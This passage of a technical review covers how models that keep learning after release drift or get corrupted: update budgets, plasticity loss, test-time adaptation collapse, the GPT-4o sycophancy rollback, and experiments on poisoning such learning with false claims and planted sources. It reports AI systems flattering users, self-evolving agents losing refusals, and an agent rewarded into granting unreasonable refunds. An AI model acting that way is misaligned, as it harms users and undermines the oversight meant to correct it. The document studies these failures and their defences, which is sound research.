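where β is close to 1. With β at 0.99, an error that appears in the fast copy for a single update moves the slow copy by 1% of the change. If it lasts for 100 updates, the slow copy moves 63% of the way. Averaging thus filters out brief accidents but not a steady push, and it delays true corrections by just as much. It also requires a second copy of whatever part of the model is learning. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses a slowly updated copy as a teacher for the fast one, though they didn't include it in their comparison.

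### STABLE: a budget for every update

A penalty discourages damage but doesn't rule it out. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, instead test each update before the model keeps it. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, writes its own training material about a passage and learns it through a LoRA adapter. The gate then checks how the adapter affects questions about the passages learned earlier. It uses one of three budgets:

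- **Exact-match drop** is the fall in the share of these questions that the model answers correctly, as another language model grades them.
- **Bits increase** is the rise in the average surprisal of the model's own answers, in bits per token. A limit of 0.08 means that the model must stay about 95% as confident per token.
- **KL divergence** is the average of log₂(updated probability / reference probability) over tokens that the updated model writes.

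If the adapter stays within budget, the program merges it into the model. Otherwise, the program searches for the largest fraction of the adapter, down to a tenth, that stays within budget. If even a tenth is too much, it rejects the adapter and leaves the weights unchanged. This works like a rollback, except that the test comes before the merge. Scaling an adapter down reduces the damage but also weakens the new knowledge.

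Hoy and Celik ran 12 sequences of eight passages for each setting. The accuracy figures below are averages over the eight passages, measured on the original model and on the model after all eight updates. The gate had nothing to check at the first update of each sequence, so it made 84 decisions per setting.

| Budget and limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adapters scaled down | Adapters rejected | Final divergence from the original (bits per token) |
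|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Exact match, 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 33 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Bits, 0.08 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 50 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Bits, 0.06 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 59 | 2 | 1.84 |
| KL, 0.7 | 32.6% | 34.5% | 15 | 9 | 1.56 |
| KL, 0.5 | 32.0% | 29.5% | 25 | 17 | 1.46 |

The paper's best result, a cumulative improvement of 40%, is the sum of eight gains that averaged five points each. Based on the reported standard errors, each "after" figure is uncertain by roughly three points, so most of the differences between budgets could be chance. Hoy and Celik also don't tabulate a run without a gate, so it is unclear how much forgetting the gate prevented. The strictest KL limit rejected the most adapters and left the model less accurate than it was before any learning.

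The last column shows the effect of a moving anchor in a real language model. Under the KL limit of 0.5, the average divergence from one version to the next never exceeded 0.39, but after eight updates the divergence from the original model was 1.46, almost three times the limit. The true divergence between versions may have been larger, because the researchers removed extreme values from these averages. A limit measured from the released model would have bounded the total, but it would also have left less and less room for each new passage.

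Each budget can miss some kinds of damage. A model that has become more confident in a wrong answer can still meet the bits budget. The exact-match budget covers only the questions on the list, so a model can learn a false fact and still pass if that fact affects none of them. The list also grows with every update. If each update adds one question, then after 1,000 updates a search with five trials would need 5,000 answers before the model could accept the next passage.

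### Losing the ability to learn

These restraints all limit learning on purpose, but long training alone can also reduce a network's plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the token tables) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which it had not been trained on.

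At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, as practice with other languages would suggest. Later, every model got worse. The effect was small, and larger models held out longer. The onset fitted

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token turns and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

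These are long extrapolations, but they fit an earlier finding that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Three small models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so changes of language can't be the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a cause inside the networks. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but none of the internal measurements tracked the decline in every model.

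A deployed model that updates on only a few surprising messages would take a very long time to train on another trillion tokens, so the greater concern is that it may have lost much of its plasticity before release. The kind of data could also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks keep their plasticity longer when tasks change gradually. A surprise gate removes routine messages and passes on abrupt changes, and no one appears to have measured whether this makes a language model lose plasticity faster.

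Some of the proposed remedies conflict with stability. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or restarting inactive units from random values. Both move the weights away from the released model, which the developer wants to preserve.

### Surprising inputs need the largest changes

The restraints also work against the surprise gate, which selects the inputs that call for the biggest changes. Suppose the single weight from the earlier example is the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and the wrong one. At −4, the wrong answer is about 55 times as probable as the right one. The new data would raise the difference to +2, but with equal pulls the update stops halfway, at −1, where the wrong answer is still more probable. A milder error that starts at −1 ends at +0.5, which makes the right answer more probable.

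A gate at 1.65 nats, the threshold in Choi's Autolearn, would select the wrong one of these errors. In the first case, the right answer has a surprisal of 4.02 nats, so the gate opens, but the update fails to correct the error. In the second, the surprisal is only 1.31 nats, so the gate stays shut even though an update could have corrected the error. With this gate, one update corrects only errors with a surprisal between 1.65 and 2.13 nats in this small example. The failed update in the first case also lowers the right answer's surprisal to 1.31 nats, so the gate won't open for it again, even though the model still answers wrongly.

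Penalties on outputs behave similarly if the developer measures them on the corrected text. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the right answer's probability to 0.9 while the probabilities of the wrong answers all shrink by the same factor.

| Probability before | Surprisal (nats) | Divergence, averaged over the released model's predictions | Divergence, averaged over the updated model's predictions |
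|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1/16 | 2.77 | 1.93 | 2.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.30 | 7.96 |

The first kind of divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive, levels off at 2.30 as surprisal rises, so correcting a very confident error adds little more divergence than correcting a moderate one. The second kind, which STABLE uses, keeps growing with surprisal. STABLE avoids part of this problem by measuring divergence on earlier passages rather than the new one, so its gate counts only the side effects of a correction. But if an earlier passage contains the error, the budget limits how far the model can correct it.

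In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, learning from the model's own attempts caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised training. But this method is hardest to use on surprising facts, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.0001 would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to produce it once and earn a reward. So somebody has to supply the answer, and training on supplied answers usually caused more forgetting.

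A developer could relax the penalty whenever the gate opens, so that surprising corrections can change the weights more. However, a lie that contradicts something the model has learned well would also open the gate and relax the penalty.

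## Drift over long runs without labels or review

A stability penalty slows changes to a model's weights, but the direction of those changes depends on the training signal. In most of the designs so far, that signal came from text that someone else had written. A model can also learn from its own predictions or from users' reactions to its answers, in which case each update affects the signal for the next. Researchers have studied this feedback loop longest in image classifiers, where some tests run for millions of images.

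### Classifiers that train on their own guesses

An image classifier gives each picture a probability for every class it knows. Its accuracy falls in fog or when the camera is dusty. Test-time adaptation adjusts some of the weights to the new pictures as they arrive, without labels. Tent, a method that much later work builds on, trains the classifier to lower the entropy of its own predictions, which raises the probability of the class it already rates most likely.

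Two classes are enough to show how this works. Let d be the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat", and p the resulting probability of "dog". A gradient step on the entropy changes d by

learning rate × d × p(1 − p).

The change has the same sign as d, so it always favours the class that already has the higher probability. If the picture shows a cat and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, Tent raises that probability, whereas a step on the true label would lower it.

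Two successors, EATA and SAR, train only on inputs whose predictions have low entropy. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran EATA on 1,000 classes with an entropy limit of 2.76 nats, roughly that of an even split among 16 classes. EATA also gives confident predictions more influence on the update, skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, and uses a penalty to keep the weights near their original values.

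This low-entropy gate is the reverse of a surprise gate. A surprise gate can select errors because the text supplies the right token. Tent and EATA have no right answer to learn from, so training on an uncertain prediction often reinforces a wrong guess, and skipping it is safest. The low-entropy gate still lets confident errors through. If a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95, a surprise gate would at worst leave that error alone, whereas EATA trains on it. A language model that trains on its own answers has the same problem.

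### How confidence leads to collapse

The lowest possible entropy is zero, and a classifier can reach it by putting every picture in the same class with complete certainty. A small example shows how training drifts toward this outcome. Suppose a classifier scores three pictures at 2, 1 and −0.5, and correctly classifies the first two as dogs and the third as a cat. Training adjusts only b, a number added to all three scores, with a learning rate of 1.

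In the first step, the dogs raise b by 0.41 in total and the cat lowers it by 0.12, a net rise of 0.29. The cat's score is now −0.21, and in the second step it lowers b by only 0.05, while the dogs still raise it by 0.41. The cat's score is then +0.15, and the classifier calls it a dog. From then on, all three pictures raise b. A gate at 0.6 nats would have made this worse, because it would have excluded the cat, the only picture lowering b, from the start. EATA's rule against repetitive predictions addresses this problem.

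To test long runs, Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million pictures, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of damage, such as blur, gradually gave way to another. They ran nine streams at each of three levels of difficulty, and counted a method as collapsed if it ended up less accurate than the same classifier with frozen weights. The table gives mean accuracy.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
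|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb is EATA without the weight penalty, plus a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. The researchers meant it as a crude baseline, but it beat every published method they tried. It works because these classifiers adapt quickly. Accuracy on a new kind of damage peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a reset lost little accuracy and came before most of the decline.

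The ranking of methods depended on the length of the test. On the shorter benchmark, EATA scored 41.8% with its weight penalty and 43.8% without it, so a developer choosing by that score would have dropped the penalty that prevents collapse on longer streams. Even with the penalty, EATA on a different network, a vision transformer, beat the frozen model on the short test but fell below it on the medium streams, at 38.5% against 42.0%. Press and colleagues also checked whether the size of the weights could warn of collapse. The weights kept growing during training, but the rapid growth came only after accuracy had collapsed.

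### Frozen teachers and better-timed resets

Many later methods train the classifier on targets from a teacher, which is a slowly averaged copy of the classifier like the one in the previous section. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows why this only postpones collapse. If the teacher keeps a fraction β of its old weights at each step, the original model's share after n steps is βⁿ. With the usual β of 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of later versions of the classifier, including their errors.

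One experiment repeated a standard sequence of corrupted images 20 times. With an averaged teacher and a simple training loss, accuracy was 27.3% over one pass and 7.9% over all 20, compared with 18.0% for a classifier that never adapted. With a teacher frozen at the original weights, accuracy was 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over all 20. The frozen teacher also produces noisy targets, but its mistakes don't grow as the classifier changes.

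A frozen teacher also limits how much the classifier can learn. One method, CoTTA, reached 52.8% accuracy on the 20 passes with an averaged teacher and only 35.4% with a frozen one. That advantage may not last. When Sójka and colleagues tried CoTTA with a slower average, it was ahead of the frozen teacher after 20 passes but well behind after 100. The number of pictures that the original classifier got right but the adapted one got wrong rose throughout, which overall accuracy did not show.

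Across five long tests with batches of 64 images, RDumb, a crude baseline from 2023, still led with an average accuracy of 53.3%. EATA averaged 50.5%, the best method with a frozen teacher 50.4%, SAR 49.6% and Tent 17.4%. With batches of ten, the best frozen-teacher method led RDumb, 48.8% to 46.2%.

RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, while SAR resets only when its predictions become extremely confident. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses a more sensitive trigger. Its method averages the classifier's scores over a batch of images, converts the result to probabilities and computes the negative entropy, which the paper calls concentration. With 1,000 classes, concentration ranges from −6.91, when the probability is spread evenly, to 0, when one class has all of it. When concentration rises above its running average, the method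 restores the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the excess is large.

Lim and colleagues added this scheme to a recent method called ROID. On the hardest streams from the RDumb test, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with triggered resets. In another test, where the length of each kind of damage varied at random, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while triggered resets raised it to 21.6%. Accuracy also improved when a lower threshold made the program reset more often than necessary.

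A reset does more damage to a deployed language model than to an image classifier. The classifier can relearn to classify foggy pictures from the next few thousand it receives, but a chatbot that loses a customer's correction can't relearn it until somebody sends it again.

### Language models on a long stream

Language models that train on incoming text have some protection against this kind of collapse. TLM, Hu and colleagues' method of training on users' questions, lowers the surprisal of words that a person wrote. Predicting the same word everywhere would raise TLM's loss but lower Tent's. The people who write the questions can still be wrong, and training on a narrow range of questions can still weaken other skills. Hu and colleagues found that training LoRA adapters caused less forgetting than updating the full model. However, the run in which their model learned while answering made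 at most 50 updates, and RDumb's classifiers were still improving at that point.

A falling loss is also weak evidence that a model is learning anything useful. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that a model can get better at predicting a stream of text and still fail to recall the new facts in it. The paper calls for comparisons, like the one by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, between a model that keeps its updates and one that starts afresh. It also calls for tests of three things that loss on nearby text doesn't measure: whether a lesson carries over to other cases, whether it leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and whether it holds up against conflicting information.

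Lim and colleagues' alarm would not transfer easily to a chatbot either. When a classifier collapses, its range of predictions shrinks, but a chatbot could become steadily more flattering, or more willing to help with dubious requests, while its language remained varied.

### When users' reactions become the training signal

A plain surprise gate trains a model to predict what users type, which doesn't in itself reward pleasing them. A feedback loop forms when the system turns users' reactions into a reward, as Cursor does with its coding model, or trains on conversations that include the model's own replies.

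Suppose a chatbot grants a share p of borderline requests. Users tend to approve when it grants one, and each approval makes the next grant slightly more likely. The model needs some grants to receive approval for, and some remaining refusals to change, so a simple assumption is that each interaction raises p by

k × p(1 − p),

where k is a small number that sets the strength of the effect. This is the equation for logistic growth, in which ln[p/(1 − p)] rises by k per interaction. Going from 10% to 90% means raising that quantity from −2.20 to 2.20, which takes 4.39/k interactions. With k = 0.001, that is about 4,400, less than a minute of traffic for a service with a hundred requests a second.

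This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured k for a real chatbot. It could vary between users, and it could be negative if enough of them object to what the chatbot grants. But the arithmetic shows why slow drift is hard to notice. If the developer updates the model every 100 interactions, the first update raises p from 10% to 10.9%. On a test of 500 borderline requests, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the new version looks the same as the old one. The next few versions also look unchanged when each is compared only with the one before it, but after 44 updates the chatbot grants 90% of borderline requests.

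A fixed anchor can stop the climb. Suppose it pulls p back towards the original 10% by c × (p − 0.1) at each interaction. If c equals k, p settles at 32%, and if c is twice k, it settles at 17%. An anchor that moves to the latest version would again only slow the climb.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' reactions skewed a model's behavior. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company restored an earlier version within days. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

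OpenAI explained in a second post, *expanding on sycophancy*, that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

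Adding a useful signal can reverse which answer training favors. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one two points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, so training favors it even though the main reward hasn't changed.

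OpenAI had reviewed this update before release. The company runs automated tests, has experts talk to each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and tries the model on a small share of users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the automated tests missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly "off". The company went ahead because the model got good ratings in the user trial. The episode is evidence of how strongly user feedback can pull on a model, but not of what happens when a model learns without review. It also suggests that users' ratings are a poor way to detect drift that those ratings caused.

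### Arguments about changing goals

Some researchers worry that a model that keeps learning could come to pursue different goals, which would go beyond a change in manner such as flattery. Owen Terry and co-authors describe three ways this might happen in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026). They offer arguments and analogies, but little measurement so far.

One argument is that developers lose control of generalisation, meaning how lessons from one situation carry over to others. Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward bad conduct, but after release the tasks come from customers. Terry and co-authors compare this with how work can change people, in that those who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople often get better at manipulation. This is the least speculative of the three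 arguments because it requires only ordinary training on badly chosen rewards.

A model might also revise its own objectives. To carry out a long task, an agent has to ask whether each intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and it might ask the same about its broader aims. It could then replace a collection of ordinary values with one simple principle and follow that principle to conclusions most people would reject. A model that keeps learning could retain such reflections between sessions. The weak point in this argument is the step from questioning a subgoal to questioning the instructions themselves, and Terry and co-authors acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about it.

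Finally, goals could spread between running copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. A value that favours gaining influence over future copies would have an advantage, because it gives the model a reason to pass it on. How much this adds to drift depends on the design. In a shared model, weight updates reach every conversation anyway, so one copy doesn't need to influence another. With private adapters, a goal would have to spread through text or a common memory.

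Terry and co-authors think these risks are much worse if a model can move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and if nobody can read what it has learned. They therefore think companies are somewhat unlikely to release such models to the public, though competition could change this. They also see benefits. A developer who notices misconduct could retrain the model quickly instead of adding another line to its prompt. A model that remembers its past actions could give a better account of them, provided it is honest. Monitors could also read memories stored in plain language, though they couldn't read changes to weights in the same way.

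### Experiments on agents that train themselves

The first of these arguments has some experimental support. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that improve themselves through experience. Some agents changed their weights, while others changed their notes, tools or procedures. One of the agents that changed its weights was Absolute-Zero, in which a language model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Nobody supplies examples, and the problems contain nothing overtly harmful.

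Every model that trained on its own data did worse on the safety tests afterwards. Two models with 7 billion weights, tested every ten steps over a 200-step training run, declined gradually rather than at any single step. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Several of the Absolute-Zero models were base versions, which lack most of the training in conduct that a released chatbot receives, so released chatbots may not decline by the same amount. The model behind the third system, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, had received that training and also declined.

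Shao and colleagues tried to repair one Absolute-Zero model with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training.

Agents with frozen weights also changed when they kept notes. The researchers had a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion weights distil lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. They then asked it for harmful code, with the lessons in its context:

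| | Before | After | After, with a caution about the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests fulfilled) | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The caution told the agent to treat its notes as reference only and decide for itself. This helped, but the agent was still far less safe than before it had any notes. Safety also fell when a system optimised its own workflow for coding. The resulting workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, and the system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When agents wrote their own software tools and later reused them, an average of 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely.

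The experiments closest to the feedback loop gave agents a record of past actions and the ratings they had received. The researchers wrote these records themselves for 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often copied the highly rated actions, even when doing so harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the models acted this way without the records. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behavior, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

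In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Ten test requests give only a rough measurement, but such an abrupt change doesn't fit the smooth curve of the logistic model.

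This agent kept its lessons as text, so the researchers could find the refund in its logs, and a developer could have deleted the lesson. If the agent had trained on the same episode, training would have spread the lesson across its weights along with everything else it learned that week. To remove it, the developer would have had to restore an earlier copy and lose the rest.

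## What a surprise gate learns from false claims

No one meant to corrupt the customer-service agent that started handing out refunds, but some users will deliberately try to corrupt a deployed model by sending it statements they know are false. A surprise gate is poorly suited to stopping them, because a lie about something the model has already learned is bound to be surprising.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of q, and every possible answer is one token long. The wrong answers share the remaining probability, so no lie can have more than 1 − q, and the surprisal of a lie is at least

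−ln(1 − q).

If the model gives the truth a probability q of 0.95, every false claim scores at least 3 nats, while the truth scores 0.05. Once q passes 0.63, a gate set at 1 nat opens for every false claim, and the scores of false claims rise further above that threshold as q increases. The gate also skips the truth, so the model doesn't train on it again until training on a false claim has made it surprising. A false claim several tokens long can have a lower average score if its later tokens are easy to predict, but experiments suggest that this rarely protects a model.

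### A stream with lies mixed in

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested this in October 2026 on three open models: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and a Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They ran most of their tests on the smallest. Each model read a stream containing 400 true facts, about 120 invented people, that it could not have known. Lies made up as much as 50% of the new facts and lies combined, a share known as the poison rate. Half of the lies gave an invented person a wrong attribute. The other half altered real facts that the model already knew, using CounterFact, a public collection that pairs real facts with false rewrites.

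The claims arrived in batches of 16, and each appeared twice. The system trained a LoRA adapter on claims whose surprise was above 1 nat per token. Training already included replay of earlier claims and a fixed anchor, which penalised divergence from the original model on sentences about known facts.

With surprise as the only filter, the model absorbed 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts at every poison rate, and 68% to 86% of the lies about invented people. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a lie about a known fact only had to outrank the true answer, while a lie about an invented person had to outrank 11 to 17 alternatives. When the model freely answered questions in their original wording, it stated 98% of the lies about known facts, up from none before training. With reworded questions, no system stated more than 37%, so many of the lies were tied to one phrasing.

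To separate the gate's effect from that of training, the researchers also trained on as many randomly chosen claims from each batch as there were surprising ones. Lies made up about a quarter of the training claims either way. The model absorbed 88.9% of the lies about known facts with random selection and 99.5% with the surprise gate, although the gated model trained on 86 fewer claims per run. Most of the harm therefore came from training on an unchecked stream, and selecting by surprise added about 11 percentage points.

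The gate might do worse in real traffic, compared with random selection. Everything in this stream was new or false, so a surprise gate had little to skip. Suppose instead that 1,000 messages contain 900 familiar truths, 90 new truths and 10 false claims. A random selection of 100 would include about one false claim, while a gate that skipped only the familiar truths would admit all ten.

### An outside judge

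The most direct remedy is to have a judge approve each claim before the model trains on it. The table gives results for the smallest model at a poison rate of 30%, with a judge that is always right. Guessing would score about 6% on the new facts.

| What the model trained on | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% | 100% |
| Every claim, without replay | 19% | 92% |
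| Surprising claims | 80% | 93% |
| Surprising claims that the judge approved | 86% | 98% |
| Surprising claims, with a regression test | 74% | 92% |
| Every claim, with a stability gate | 17% | 90% |

Real judges make mistakes, so Metales and Grabenheinrich also simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time. A lie that fooled one of these judges fooled it every time. The share of lies that the model absorbed rose almost one for one with the share that the judge approved. Weaker judges also rejected more truths, so the share of new facts that the model learned fell from 80% with the most accurate judge to 60% with the least accurate. A judge's average accuracy can mislead a developer, since an attacker would look for the lies that the judge approves.

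Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a far more cautious judge than the simulated ones. The researchers gave it a trusted source sentence for half of the invented people. In each run it approved about 2 of some 170 false claims, but it also rejected about 198 of 390 true ones, nearly all of which lacked a source. The model being trained learned 51% of the new facts and no more false claims than expected by chance.

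Requiring a source before the model learns a claim is safe, but it removes much of the reason for learning from users. The developer could train on the source directly or let the model look it up, so the user's message would mainly show which source is worth reading.

### A regression test with rollback

A regression test checks whether an update has damaged something that worked before. After each batch, the program tested the model on up to 200 known facts unrelated to the batch. It measured how strongly the model preferred each true answer to a false one and compared the result with the original model's. If the preference had weakened more than it normally did during training on true claims, the program restored the previous adapter.

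With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test caused about 38 rollbacks per run. Lies made up 14.7% of the learned claims with the test and 15.3% without it. The test cut the share of lies absorbed from 31% to 20%, but it also cut the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%, a slightly larger proportional drop. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, the test caused only two rollbacks per run, and lies made up 5.3% of the learned claims with or without it.

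Metales and Grabenheinrich built this test as their main safety check and call the result disappointing. Their explanation is that a lie about one fact barely affects the model's answers about unrelated ones. Rolling back a whole batch is also crude, because it discards true claims along with the lies. If 15% of the accepted claims are lies, a typical batch of 16 has two or three lies and 13 or 14 truths.

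They also tried a simplified version of STABLE, the method that limits how much damage each update can do. It accepted every claim but rolled back a batch if accuracy on the test facts fell by more than two points. At a poison rate of 50%, it rolled back 94 of 100 batches. At a poison rate of 30%, it kept 90% of the old facts, the lowest figure in the table, although the researchers write that this gate protects old facts.

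In other experiments, however, false updates damaged unrelated knowledge. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) taught models of up to 6 billion weights 2,000 facts, followed by 1,000 more. When the later facts concerned new subjects, the models kept most of the earlier ones. When the later facts contradicted what the models knew, the models also lost much of their unrelated knowledge. The results may differ because Metales and Grabenheinrich trained on small batches, with an anchor and replay. A regression test might therefore detect a large number of contradictions but miss a single false claim. It would also flag a large number of true corrections.

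### Conflict with the original model

The conflict check holds back claims that are at least 6 nats per token less probable than the original model's own answer, and it needs no judge. With only this check added to the surprise gate, the model absorbed 24% of lies about known facts, down from at least 99%.

A common measure of how well such a score separates two groups is the AUC (area under the curve). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true new fact, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The smallest model's AUC was 0.83 for 200 lies about known facts and 200 true new facts.

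The AUC doesn't show how much review a particular threshold would require. At a threshold of 6 nats, the check held back 76% of the lies and 27% of the true new facts. With equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of the held-back claims were lies. If only 1% of 10,000 claims were lies, the check would hold back 76 lies and about 2,670 truths, so reviewers would read about 36 claims for every lie they found. In a run with a judge, the check reduced the number of claims the judge had to read by 43%, but around 180 claims still needed review even when trusted sources were available. The study didn't measure the cost of that review.

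For lies about invented people, the check's AUC was 0.49, because the original model had no answer for them to contradict. For known facts, the original model's confidence in its own answer worked as well as the check, with an AUC of 0.84, even though it doesn't depend on the claim. The check therefore seems to detect mainly that a claim is about something the model has learned.

An attacker who can run the original model, as anyone can if it is open, can also pick lies that the model won't flag. Only 23% of the lies about known facts would qualify, but each of these was 4.4 times as likely as an average one to get past both the check and a real judge.

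### Why a correction looks like a lie

A more basic problem with the conflict check is that true news can contradict the model just as a lie does, as when a company replaces its chief executive. Metales and Grabenheinrich added 100 such updates to the stream, and the check held back 75% of them, compared with 77% of the lies, with an AUC of 0.53 for telling the two apart.

Bayes' rule shows how little a warning from this check is worth:

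odds of a lie after the warning = odds before × (0.77 / 0.75).

If half of all claims that contradict the model are lies, then 51% of the claims it flags are lies. So the warning detects a contradiction but gives no useful evidence about which side is right. The self-check in Choi's Autolearn has the same weakness.

The experiment made updates and lies unusually hard to tell apart, because both were false rewrites from CounterFact and the researchers declared the updates true within the experiment. Real updates may look more plausible, since a new prime minister is usually a politician the model already knows, but an attacker can also choose a well-known politician.

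Outside judges had similar trouble. These were two language models small enough to run on a laptop, phi4 with 14 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The instructions for both stated that any source provided was correct. The table gives the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
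| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update of a known fact with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update of a known fact without a source | 4% | 1% |

The judges rejected most of the sourced updates, even though they were shown a source confirming each one. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because CounterFact includes facts that could hardly change, such as an actress's mother tongue, and there is reason to doubt a source that contradicts one.

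Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the same tendency when they asked 13 language models whether an answer matched a supplied reference, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random name or term, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test. The tendency to disregard a supplied source may therefore be mostly a fault of older or smaller judges, although matching a reference is easier than deciding whether a claim is true.

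Making the judge more obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge that approves whatever its source confirms will approve a lie with a forged source as well as a genuine correction. The judge and the conflict check may also miss some of the same lies. The conflict check would have caught 77% of all known-fact lies, but only 62% of those the real judges accepted. This is weak evidence, since the comparison rests on only 28 distinct claims.

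### Trusted sources and planted ones

Finally, Metales and Grabenheinrich added a separate route for contradictions. If the conflict check held back a claim that a trusted source also stated, the model learned it without the judge's approval. The table shows results for the smallest model at a poison rate of 30%, with sources for half of the true claims and a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time.

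| Checks in use | Known-fact lies absorbed | Updates learned | New facts learned | Old facts kept | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise gate only | 100% | 99% | 77% | 88% | 257 |
| Gate and judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 93% | 44 |
| Gate, judge and conflict check | 7% | 24% | 60% | 97% | 32 |
| All of these and trusted sources | 9% | 62% | 72% | 94% | 24 |

The full system had the lowest share of lies among the claims it learned, and the ranking was the same for the other two models. By assumption no lie had a matching source, so the new route could only add truths. This lowered the share from 32% to 24% without sources catching more lies. With the route, the model absorbed slightly more lies about known facts and forgot a few more old facts. The route helped most with the real judges, which had blocked most updates. With phi4, it raised the share of updates learned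 from 19% to 47%.

The researchers then let the attacker plant sources. When 10% of the lies about known facts had a matching source, the route admitted four lies per run, and the rate rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 learned claims. At 30%, the route admitted 18 lies per run and the rate reached 65, compared with 41 for the gate and judge alone. The model then absorbed 29% of the lies about known facts instead of 8%. The benefit of letting sources overrule the judge therefore depends on keeping attackers from writing those sources.

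Honest sources can also go out of date. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, no lies got through the gate, but the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

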